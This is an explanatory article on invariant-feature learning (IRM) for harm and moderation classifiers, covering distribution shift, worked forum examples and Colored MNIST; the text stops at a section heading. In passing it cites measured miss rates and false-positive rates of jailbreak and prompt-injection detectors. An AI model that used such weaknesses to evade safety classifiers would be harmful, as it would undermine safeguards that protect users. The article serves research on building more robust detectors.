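# Invariant-feature learning for harm classifiers: robustness to new settings and the predictive information it discards

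## What harm classifiers do and how their data change

Invariant-feature learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a classifier on data from several sources and push it to rely only on features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every source. The reasoning is that a relation that held on five websites has a fair chance of holding on a sixth, while one that varied among the five probably won't. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known of these methods and introduced much of the vocabulary.

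A harm classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. The term covers detectors of toxic comments and hate speech on public forums, as well as guard models, which screen users' prompts to a language model or its answers. A long-running example is Perspective API, a Google-backed service that scores comments for publishers and platforms. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page. Developers train harm classifiers on text from some places and then run them on text from others, which is why invariant-feature learning might matter.

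### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A harm classifier takes a piece of text, such as a comment, a prompt or a whole conversation, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more likely the text is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on every text that scores above it by hiding the comment, refusing the request or passing the case to a reviewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. A small model reads the internal activations of the language model Gemini while Gemini processes a prompt, scores the prompt for signs of a cyberattack, and can trigger a countermeasure if the score exceeds the threshold.

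A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts flagged, and recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts caught. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports a test of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. The model flagged 29 of 600 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 4.8%. It caught 4,241 of 5,761 harmful prompts and missed 1,520, a recall of 73.6%.

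Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives but makes it miss more harmful texts. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested three thresholds on PromptGuard, a Meta detector of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a language model is asked to process). At the default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. Reducing false positives to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which it caught 12.8% of attacks.

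Operators care so much about that low end because nearly all the text they handle is harmless. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company removed less than 1% of them for breaking its rules. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts would flag a billion of them in every hundred billion.

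Precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, also falls sharply when harmful texts are rare. Llama Guard's precision in the test above was 99.3%, but nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 1.5%. Live systems can do far better. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the company's enforcement precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, though these figures describe the whole enforcement process and not one classifier.

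Developers account for this asymmetry. When Kramár and colleagues set their threshold, they weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited how widely the company could deploy them. The replacement classifiers flag 0.05% of traffic.

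The usual way to report performance is to fix a false-positive rate and state the recall at that rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this at 1%, 5% and 10%. Research papers more often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but that also makes it a little misleading. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that some jailbreak detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of a particular type at a low false-positive rate.

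### Environments and three kinds of shift

An environment is a data source with its own distribution of texts and labels, such as one platform, language, user group or dataset. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the examples regardless of environment and looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss. The loss on an example is a number that grows as the classifier's score moves away from the correct label. The justification for ERM assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. This assumption holds for in-distribution testing, which uses fresh data from the training environments, but not for out-of-distribution testing, which deliberately uses data from an environment absent from training.

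Here, *x* is a text and *y* is its label. Environments can differ in which texts occur, how often the harmful label occurs, or which label a given text receives.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of texts, *P*(*x*), while any given text keeps its label. It can greatly increase a classifier's false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails. With the same definition of an attack, it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs of software tools, which AI agents read as they work, in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. Less unusual shifts can also raise the rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, and one detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending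 on the language model it was attached to. The rate can even differ widely within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26% of those in a harder one.

Label shift is a change in the base rate, *P*(*y*), the share of texts that are harmful, while harmful texts and harmless texts each look the same as before. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision changes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) illustrates this with a detector that ranks attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly. With 90 harmless inputs to every 10 attacks, its precision is 0.893. With 999 harmless inputs to every attack, which is closer to real traffic, its precision at the same threshold is 0.070, so about thirteen out of fourteen alarms are false. A moderation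 team would see a similar drop in precision if it moved a classifier from a forum with many harmful posts to one with few.

Concept shift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability that a given text *x* receives the label *y*. In January 2025 Meta changed its hateful conduct rules to allow posts calling gay people mentally ill, which it had previously banned, on Facebook, Threads and Instagram (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) lists other newly allowed posts, including ones that call an ethnic group "filth". A classifier whose only input is the text gives such a post the same score before and after the change, so it is wrong under one of the two policies whatever features it uses. Fixing this requires new labels or an input that identifies the policy in force.

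A move to a new platform or language often brings some of each kind of shift. The distinction still matters because resetting the threshold can correct for much of the label shift but can't fix errors on posts whose label has flipped.

### How ordinary training comes to rely on an unstable feature

The standard example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by telling grass from sand, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Pasture is an unstable feature, meaning that it predicts the label in some environments but its relation to the label changes between them.

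In moderation, the counterpart is often the name of a group that people attack. Suppose a developer trains a toxicity classifier on comments from two news sites of equal size, and half the comments on each site mention a religious minority. Of the comments that mention the minority, 40% are harmful on one site and 60% on the other. Of those that don't, 10% are harmful on both sites. Some remarks are ambiguous, such as one noting that another family from the minority has moved in next door, because their wording doesn't show whether they are harmful. Assume that ambiguous remarks are harmful at the same rates as the rest. The score that minimises average loss on the pooled data is then the pooled frequency, which is 0.5 for an ambiguous remark that mentions the minority and 0.1 for the same remark without the mention. With a threshold of 0.4, the system flags every ambiguous comment that mentions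 the minority and no other ambiguous comments.

The mention is informative on those two sites, and a classifier that ignored it would have a higher loss, so using it is correct by ERM's standard. On a third site, members of the minority talk among themselves, and only 5% of the comments that mention the minority are harmful. The classifier still gives the remark a score of 0.5, and moderation removes comments by the people it was meant to protect.

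Every comment in this example could have the same label on all three sites. The mix of comments differs between sites, and that alone is enough to change how a single feature relates to the label. So a feature can be unstable even when there is no concept shift in the full text, and a classifier can fail to transfer even when moderators agree about every post.

Annotators of Civil Comments, a large collection of reader comments on news articles, labelled about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of comments overall (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020, *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*). Adragna and colleagues expect the link between the mention of a race and toxicity to be strong on a white supremacist forum and far weaker on a forum that welcomes diversity.

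The gap between 40% on one site and 60% on the other was evidence in the training data that the feature is unstable, but pooling replaced both numbers with 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize machine-learning researchers in general for shuffling their data to make training and test sets resemble each other, which loses the information about what changed from source to source. Invariant-feature methods keep the sources separate during training and use the differences between them.

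### Testing on a source left out of training

The same shuffling makes the usual test misleading. In a random split, the developer mixes all the data, sets aside perhaps a fifth for testing, and trains on the rest, so every environment appears in both sets in about the same proportions. In the example above, about 50% of the test comments that mention the minority would be harmful, as in training, so relying on the mention would raise the classifier's test result. A larger test set would only estimate this inflated result more precisely.

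Leave-one-environment-out testing removes the overlap. With *K* environments, the developer trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment, training *K* classifiers in total. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran both kinds of test on a detector of malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 under random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The detector scored 0.997 on the official test sets that some of the datasets supply, which did not reveal the drop because they come from the same sources as the training data.

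The way people assemble such collections is part of the explanation. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of those eleven datasets, such as the layout of an email, also identifies the label. But large drops also appeared on datasets with mixed labels, so single-label datasets cannot fully explain them. A drop also doesn't prove that unstable features caused it, because the dataset left out of training may contain attacks unlike any in the others.

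The test has other limits. If the datasets were collected in similar ways, leaving one out is a mild change, and the result will still overestimate performance in deployment. If they look little like real traffic, the result could be too high or too low. The test also measures transfer to existing data, not resistance to an attacker who adapts to the classifier. Kramár and colleagues took a related precaution by making every test set differ from the training and validation data. For ordinary traffic, they trained on prompts from one Google product, set the threshold on non-coding prompts from another, and tested on coding prompts.

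A fair test can reveal the problem but not how to fix it. The obvious remedy is to stop the classifier from using mentions of the minority, and the example of the three sites shows what would happen. Every ambiguous comment would get the same score, 0.3. On the two original sites, the average loss on those comments (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) would rise from 0.51 to 0.61. On the third site, it would fall from 0.51 to 0.42 if half the comments there also mention the minority. But if the third site were more hostile, with 70% of the comments that mention the minority being harmful, the loss would rise from 0.51 to 0.70, and the developer would do better to leave the classifier unchanged. When does dropping unstable features make a harm classifier more reliable, and what are the drawbacks?

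## Three meanings of an invariant feature

In the three-site example, half of the comments on each training site mentioned a minority, but the mention predicted harm at different rates on the two sites. By one widely used definition, the mention is an invariant feature because it was equally common on both sites. Researchers use "invariant" for at least three different conditions, and a harm classifier that meets one can violate the others.

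### What each condition permits and forbids

A representation, written Φ(*X*), is whatever a classifier computes from a text *X* before its last step turns the result into a score. It can be one feature, such as the presence of a slur, or hundreds of numbers inside a neural network. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) sorts earlier methods by the distribution each is designed to hold constant across environments: *P*(Φ), *P*(Φ | *Y*) or *P*(*Y* | Φ), where *Y* is the label.

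Feature alignment means that *P*(Φ) is the same in every environment. If slurs appear in 1% of comments on one forum and 5% on another, a representation that records slurs violates it. The appeal of feature alignment is that a developer can check it without any labels from the new environment. But because it ignores labels, it permits a feature that signals harm on one site and nothing on another, as long as the feature is equally common on both. It also forces the classifier to flag the same share of texts everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one environment in which half the examples are positive and another in which nine in ten are. A classifier that is always right in the first environment would flag half the examples in the second as well, so its accuracy there could be at most 60%. (They put the maximum at 20%, which seems to be a slip.)

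Class-conditional alignment means that *P*(Φ | *Y*), the distribution of Φ within the harmful class and within the harmless class, is the same in every environment. The base rate of harm can still vary, as in label shift. The condition rules out features whose frequency within a class varies, even if their meaning stays the same. For example, if most harmful comments are threats on one forum and slurs on another, a representation that distinguishes threats from slurs violates the condition, even though both are harmful on both forums.

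Arjovsky and colleagues analyse a case in which labels are noisy and only the mix of inputs differs between environments. They conclude that class-conditional alignment would almost always rule out every useful representation, even though the raw input predicts the label equally well in every environment. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) makes the related argument that, in images, the features that determine an object's class can fail both kinds of alignment when the environments contain different objects.

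An invariant predictor exists when *P*(*Y* | Φ) is the same in every environment, so that a given value of Φ always implies the same probability of harm, even if that value is a hundred times as common in one environment as in another. IRM looks for such a predictor. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates the condition as independence, meaning that once Φ(*X*) is known, the environment the text came from adds no information about the label. The condition applies only to values of Φ that the environments have in common, so it does not cover kinds of text that appear in just one of them.

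None of these conditions ensures that a representation is useful. A representation that gives every text the same value satisfies both kinds of alignment, and also yields an invariant predictor if the base rates are equal across settings. Training methods therefore combine an invariance condition with the ordinary loss.

### Why the conditions conflict when base rates differ

Consider a cue, such as a particular insult, that appears in 40% of harmful comments and 2% of harmless ones. It is 20 times as likely in harmful text. Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm for a comment that contains the cue:

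odds of harm given the cue = 20 × odds of harm before seeing the cue

On Forum A, 2% of comments are harmful, so the prior odds are 0.02/0.98, and a comment with the cue has a 29% probability of being harmful. On Forum B, where 11% of comments are harmful, that probability is 71%. Forums C and D have about the same base rates as A and B, but here the rates differ because the cue is ten times as common on Forum D. On both C and D, 50% of comments with the cue are harmful, compared with 1% of comments without it.

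| | Forum A | Forum B | Forum C | Forum D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 11% | 2% | 11% |
| Comments with the cue | 2.8% | 6.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Harmful comments with the cue | 40% | 40% | 51% | 93% |
| Harmless comments with the cue | 2% | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Probability of harm given the cue | 29% | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of harm without the cue | 1.2% | 7.0% | 1% | 1% |

Between Forums A and B, the cue satisfies class-conditional alignment but doesn't give an invariant predictor. Between Forums C and D, the reverse is true. Feature alignment fails for both pairs.

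This conflict arises whenever base rates differ, because an informative but imperfect representation can then meet at most one of the three conditions. If *P*(Φ) and *P*(*Y* | Φ) are both constant, the base rate must be constant too, because it is the average of *P*(*Y* | Φ) over the values of Φ. If *P*(Φ) and *P*(Φ | *Y*) are both constant while the base rate changes, Φ must be equally distributed in harmful and harmless texts, which makes it useless for telling them apart. By Bayes' rule, *P*(Φ | *Y*) and *P*(*Y* | Φ) can both stay constant while the base rate changes only if Φ determines the label.

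When base rates are equal across environments, class-conditional alignment implies the other two conditions, which may be why the three are easy to confuse. For instance, Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse IRM in a model where every environment has the same base rate, and the invariant features in that model satisfy all three conditions. In moderation data, base rates are rarely equal across environments.

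A developer who knows the base rates on Forums A and B can keep the cue and multiply the odds by about six when moving the classifier from A to B. A method that requires an invariant predictor would treat the cue as unstable and try to discard it. Resampling the training data until half of each forum's comments are harmful would also work, because the cue would then imply a 95% probability of harm on both forums. But on Forums C and D, the same resampling would make the cue less consistent, implying a 98% probability of harm on one and 89% on the other. The right choice therefore depends on what causes the base rates to differ.

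### Why direct causes predict stably

The link between causation and invariance comes from invariant causal prediction, a method for discovering causes from data that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They describe each variable by an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, and each environment results from some set of interventions.

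Suppose moderators rule on a comment based on its wording and how many warnings its author has had, and authors sometimes appeal when a ruling goes against them. One site attracts ruder writers, another wipes old warnings, and a third makes it easier to appeal. None of these differences changes how moderators reach a ruling, so a comment with a given wording and number of warnings is equally likely to be ruled harmful on every site. In general, interventions on other variables leave the label's own equation intact, so the label's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same.

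Other sets of features can relate to the label differently from site to site. Wording alone does, because the same wording is ruled harmful more often on a site whose authors have more warnings. The topic of the article under discussion affects rulings only through the wording, so its relation to the label changes if one site's readers become more heated about that topic. Appeals are an effect of the label, and the absence of one is much weaker evidence of a harmless ruling where appealing takes an hour than where it takes one click.

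Peters and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They test every subset of the candidate variables, keep each subset whose relation to the target appears the same in all environments, and claim as causes only the variables that all the remaining subsets share. If their assumptions hold and each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the probability is at least 95% that every variable they claim is a direct cause. With only one environment they can't claim any causes, because even the empty set of variables passes. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable added, so it can't be applied directly to raw text. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to learn a suitable representation instead.

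The converse fails, because an invariant feature need not be a cause. If every site in the data handled appeals in the same way and had the same base rate, appeals would predict rulings equally well everywhere and would pass any test of invariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues present the label as the cause of the invariant features in their model, but they note that the same data could arise if the features determined the probability of the label.

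Arjovsky and colleagues argue that only the label's direct causes remain invariant if the environments include every possible intervention that leaves the label's own mechanism unchanged. A developer with data from five platforms has far fewer interventions than that, so a feature that is invariant across them may be a cause of the label or an effect whose mechanism hasn't yet changed. An effect transfers just as well as a cause if it stays stable in deployment, but the developer has less reason to expect that stability.

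### Which way causation runs for harm labels

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, classifies prediction problems by how people collected the data. A problem is causal if the text causes the label, as when an annotator labels existing text, and anti-causal if the label came first and shaped the text. The survey classes review sentiment as anti-causal, presumably because the reviewer's opinion comes before the review.

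Harm labels can be causal or anti-causal. Most toxicity datasets contain judgements that annotators made after reading a comment, which makes them causal. A label meant to record the author's intent, such as whether a user is trying to break into someone else's network, is anti-causal because the intent came before the text and produced it. Labels are also anti-causal when a developer asks people to write attacks and labels the results as attacks. A large training collection can easily contain both. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) recommends recording the causal direction when collecting language data, and for harm data this would mean noting whether each label came before or after its text.

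The causal direction suggests which condition to expect. If the share of users with harmful intent rises but they write as they did before, *P*(Φ | *Y*) stays constant and the base rate changes, as on Forums A and B. If more comments of a certain kind arrive and annotators judge each one as before, *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays constant, as *P*(*Y* | Φ) does on Forums C and D. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) formalizes this idea. Each of the three conditions follows from a different causal structure, and class-conditional alignment follows from the anti-causal one. Imposing a condition is justified only if it matches the structure that generated the data.

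In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when the task is to predict annotations and the annotation process is nearly deterministic and shared across environments. *P*(*Y* | *X*) is then already stable, which weakens the case for invariance methods. But ERM can still go wrong if the data are limited, if the environments contain very different texts, or if the model can't represent the true rule. The ambiguous remarks on the three news sites are another exception, because their wording didn't determine the label and the classifier relied on the mention of the minority.

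### Counterfactual invariance

Moderators often want a classifier whose score doesn't change when a comment names a different group, which is a more specific requirement than stability across sites. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalise it in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let *Z* be an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be the text that would have existed if *Z* had been *z*, with everything else the same. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′. This condition applies to individual texts, whereas the three conditions above apply to distributions.

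Nobody observes both versions of a comment, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences that a developer can check in ordinary data. In an anti-causal problem, the scores must be independent of *Z* among harmful texts and, separately, among harmless texts. In a causal problem where a hidden common cause links *Z* to the label, the scores must be independent of *Z* overall. For example, an article about immigration might attract both mentions of a minority and hostile comments. If the link arises instead from how people selected the data, the scores must again be independent of *Z* within each class, provided that *Z* has no real bearing on the label. These requirements are necessary for counterfactual invariance but don't guarantee it. They resemble class-conditional alignment and feature alignment, except that *Z* is an attribute of the text rather than the environment it came from.

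Choosing the wrong requirement can make a classifier less robust and less accurate. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews with penalties that pushed it towards one type of independence or the other. In an anti-causal test, they planted a meaningless signal in the words "the" and "a" and then reversed it. With the penalty for independence within each class, the reversal changed 1.4% of predicted labels. With the penalty for overall independence, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal test, which swapped positive and negative adjectives, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap. Matching penalties also gave the best accuracy when the link between the attribute and the label changed, though they reduced accuracy somewhat on data like the training set.

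The theory also guarantees that, under suitable causal assumptions and if the base rate stays the same, the counterfactually invariant classifier with the lowest training loss will have the lowest loss of any counterfactually invariant classifier in the new environment. A classifier that isn't counterfactually invariant may still do better, because it can use information that the invariant ones must ignore. For example, a remark that invokes a stereotype about one group may be harmless if it names another group. A classifier that ignores the name must score both versions the same, even if the difference would have helped predict harm on every platform.

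In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to text from several sources, including hate speech, and treat the source as *Z*. They show that a counterfactually invariant classifier keeps the same expected loss when the link between source and label changes, again only if the overall base rate stays the same. For causal problems, this result needs two more assumptions. Once the source is known, the parts of a text that it influences must add no information about the label beyond what the rest of the text provides. The label must also be the same as it would have been had the text come from another source. In their comparison of methods, removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline.

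### When annotators or policies differ

The assumption that a text would get the same label from any source fails under concept shift. Suppose that, of 1,000 posts, 60 are harmful under Meta's hateful conduct rules from before January 2025 and 40 are harmful under the looser rules that replaced them. The posts are the same, so *P*(Φ) is the same for any representation Φ of the text. If *P*(*Y* | Φ) were also the same, the base rate would be too, but it falls from 6% to 4%. So no representation of the text can give an invariant predictor here.

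Two policies could also disagree in both directions and still have equal base rates. A crude representation might then pass the test, but only by grouping posts that the policies treat differently so that the disagreements cancel out. Any feature that picks out the posts on which the policies disagree is unstable.

In causal terms, a new policy is an intervention on the label's own equation, which the theory rules out. Peters and colleagues allow no interventions on the target. Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise in the label vary, as long as the label's expected value given its direct causes stays the same. For a yes-or-no label, this makes no difference, because the expected value determines the variance. Even annotators who apply the same policy but make more random mistakes violate the assumption, although small amounts of random error may do little harm in practice.

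Training on both policies as separate environments doesn't help by itself, because a method that finds an invariant predictor must discard any feature that identifies the disputed posts.

The policy is a direct cause of the label but is missing from the text, like the author's warnings in the earlier example. Adding it as an input restores a single rule that can be the same on every platform, with the label depending on both the text and the policy. However, if the input is only a code number for each platform, a classifier can learn what the platforms in its training data ban but can't infer a new platform's rules from its code.

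## How invariant risk minimisation trains a classifier

IRM splits a classifier into the representation Φ and a final classifier *w* that turns the output of Φ into a score. Training searches for a Φ for which the same *w* is the best final classifier in every training environment.

### The two-level problem

Let *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) be the risk in environment *e*, which is the average loss there of the classifier that applies Φ and then *w*. Arjovsky and colleagues state IRM as follows:

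minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to *w* having the lowest risk of any final classifier on Φ, in every training environment *e*.

The first line rewards accurate prediction and the second imposes invariance. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the best final classifier outputs the probability of harm given Φ, so the constraint requires *P*(*Y* | Φ) to be the same in every setting. A Φ that records only the insult from the earlier example therefore satisfies the constraint on Forums C and D but not on Forums A and B, because no single *w* is best on both A and B.

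The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains optimisation problems of its own. To check one candidate Φ, a developer would have to fit the best *w* separately in every environment, and training changes Φ thousands of times. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem generally infeasible.

Sometimes no useful Φ meets the constraint. In the earlier example, ambiguous comments that mention the minority are harmful 40% of the time on the first news site and 60% on the second, so a Φ that records the mention violates the constraint. A Φ that ignores the mention also violates it, because 25% of all ambiguous comments are harmful on the first site and 35% on the second.

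Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that an exact solution minimises the worst risk over all environments that share the stable relation, including unseen ones, under certain conditions. The training data must cover every value of the stable features, Φ must have enough dimensions to hold those features, and in classification the features must leave some doubt about the label. The most demanding condition is that every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all the others. This condition is most of what a developer would want to know, and Toyota and Fukumizu offer no way to establish it in their general setting.

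### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues made the problem practical by replacing the constraint with a penalty that grows as *w* moves away from the best final classifier in each environment. The obvious penalty, the distance between the two, would prevent training by small adjustments from ever fully removing an unstable feature. As Φ reduces the weight on the feature, the best final classifier for each environment compensates by multiplying the feature by a larger and larger number. The distance therefore grows without limit as the weight approaches zero, and drops suddenly only when the weight is exactly zero.

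Invariant risk minimisation uses the gradient of each environment's risk, which is the rate at which the risk changes as the final classifier *w* changes. If *w* is the best classifier for an environment, no small change to it can lower the risk there, so the gradient is zero. The converse also holds when *w* is linear and the loss is convex, as the usual losses are, because the risk is then bowl-shaped in *w* and flat only at its minimum. The squared gradient is therefore zero exactly when *w* is optimal, and it changes smoothly as the representation Φ changes.

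One loophole remains. If Φ halves all its outputs and *w* doubles, every prediction stays the same but the gradient with respect to *w* halves. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero without making the classifier any more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by holding *w* constant. Since Φ can adapt to whatever value they choose, they set *w* to the number 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction. The result is IRMv1:

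minimise Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d*R*ᵉ(*w*·Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ] over Φ.

Although *w* is fixed at 1, the gradient with respect to *w* measures how the risk in an environment would change if *w* were slightly larger. In a harm classifier, Φ(*x*) is the log-odds of harm, so multiplying it by more than 1 makes every score more extreme. The classifier is overconfident in that environment if this would raise the risk, and underconfident if it would lower the risk. The penalty is small when the classifier's overall confidence is about right in every environment.

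λ sets the weight of the invariance penalty relative to accuracy on the training environments. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM with equal weight on each environment. As λ grows, training produces a classifier with a smaller penalty but lower training accuracy.

Measuring only overall confidence is a much weaker check than the original constraint. On the two news sites, ERM gives ambiguous comments a score of 0.5 if they mention the minority and 0.1 if they don't. The score of 0.5 is too high on one site and too low on the other. But the gradient multiplies each comment's error by its log-odds, which are zero at a score of 0.5, so these comments add nothing to it on either site. The score of 0.1 is right on both sites. The ERM classifier therefore has zero penalty on the ambiguous comments, and IRMv1 keeps the mention at any value of λ. Dropping the mention would create a penalty, because the new score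 of 0.3 is too high for the first site and too low for the second.

The penalty for keeping the mention is exactly zero only because 40% and 60% average to 50%. With rates of 50% and 70%, it would still be less than half the penalty for dropping the mention. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that isn't invariant could have both a low loss and a low penalty, and in this example the predictor that keeps the mention has both.

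The original guarantee for IRM covers only linear representations and linear final classifiers, and it requires more environments as the number of input features grows. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) cites later proofs that IRM can fail even in simple models with too few environments.

### One training step

Suppose a developer has labelled comments from three platforms and is training a neural network with IRMv1. One step goes as follows:

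1. The program draws a random batch of comments from each platform, say 64, and keeps the three batches separate.
2. The network computes the log-odds of harm for each comment. The program averages the losses within each batch, which gives three risks.
3. For each platform, the program splits the batch in half, computes the gradient with respect to *w* on each half, and multiplies the two gradients together. This product is the platform's penalty.
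4. The program adds the three risks to λ times the three penalties, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. The value of *w* stays at 1.

The third step splits the comments in half to avoid a bias in the penalty. A gradient computed from a few comments contains sampling noise, and squaring it would count that noise as a violation of invariance. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average when their gradients are multiplied. Noise is a particular concern in moderation data because harmful comments are rare. If 1% of comments are harmful, about half of all batches of 64 contain none, and the penalty estimates will be very noisy. The developer could sample more harmful comments, but that changes the base rates, which can change which features look invariant.

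Developers usually keep λ small for the first few hundred training steps and then raise it sharply. A network that outputs log-odds of zero for every text has zero penalty, because multiplying its outputs by any number leaves them unchanged. If λ is very large from the start, training can settle near this useless solution before the network has learned anything. By the time λ rises, the network has learned predictive features, including unstable ones, which the penalty then has to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the IRMv1 objective is not convex even for linear models, so the starting point of training can affect the result. Developers therefore also have to tune when λ increases.

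Once training ends, the network scores new comments like any other classifier and doesn't need to know which platform they came from.

In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) try to solve the two-level problem more directly. Their method takes a trial training step on one environment, measures the adjusted network's risk on other environments, then updates the original weights so that these trial steps work well across environments. It also penalises differences among the resulting risks. They report better out-of-distribution accuracy than IRMv1, especially when each environment has little data.

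### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem and added colour as a shortcut. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 25%. A classifier that reads every digit correctly therefore matches the final label 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but swapped the colour in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

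Colour therefore predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training, more often than shape does, but is wrong 90% of the time in testing. The calculation below compares three idealised classifiers that recognise shapes perfectly and whose confidence is optimal for the pooled training data. The losses and penalties are sums over the two training environments.

| Features used | Loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 100 |
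|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.85 | 0.0150 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Colour and shape | 0.71 | 0.0067 | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Shape only | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The classifier that uses both features has a lower ERM loss than the one that uses shape alone. However, it is slightly overconfident in the first environment and slightly underconfident in the second, which IRMv1 penalises, so shape alone has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 62. λ has to be this large because the penalties are tiny compared with the losses. At any finite λ, adding a very small weight on colour still lowers the IRMv1 objective, because the loss falls in proportion to that weight while the penalty grows with its square.

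Actual networks behaved much as this predicts. Over ten runs, ERM averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM averaged 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained with ERM on greyscale images, so that it couldn't use colour, reached 73.0% in the test environment. The maximum for any classifier that ignores colour is 75%. IRM therefore achieved most of the possible accuracy, although nobody had specified that colour was the feature to ignore.

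The result depends heavily on how the developer chooses λ and the other settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated the test with a random search over 20 combinations of settings. When they picked the combination with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 10.1% with the colours reversed and ERM scored 10.0%. When they picked using data from the test environment, IRM scored 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. A classifier that uses colour is more accurate in the training environments, so choosing by accuracy there favours settings that barely enforce invariance. IRM also scored only 10.0% when they picked settings by leaving out one training environment at a time. A developer moving a classifier to a truly new platform has no labelled data from it to tune on.

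The design of Colored MNIST also makes it a favourable test. Its only unstable feature, colour, has two values, and the environment labels correctly separate the data by how reliable colour is. The base rate, mix of digits and rate of label noise are the same in every environment, so digit shape satisfies all three invariance conditions. The 25% label noise makes shape less predictive than colour. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would be much less useful to ERM.

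The choice of test environment also helps IRM. A classifier that predicts from colour alone is right as often as colour agrees with the label, so it would beat IRM's 66.9% accuracy wherever the two agree more than about 67% of the time. Reversing the relation between colour and label makes that classifier less accurate than guessing, whereas a move between platforms may only weaken a shortcut.

### Other penalties and the conditions they enforce

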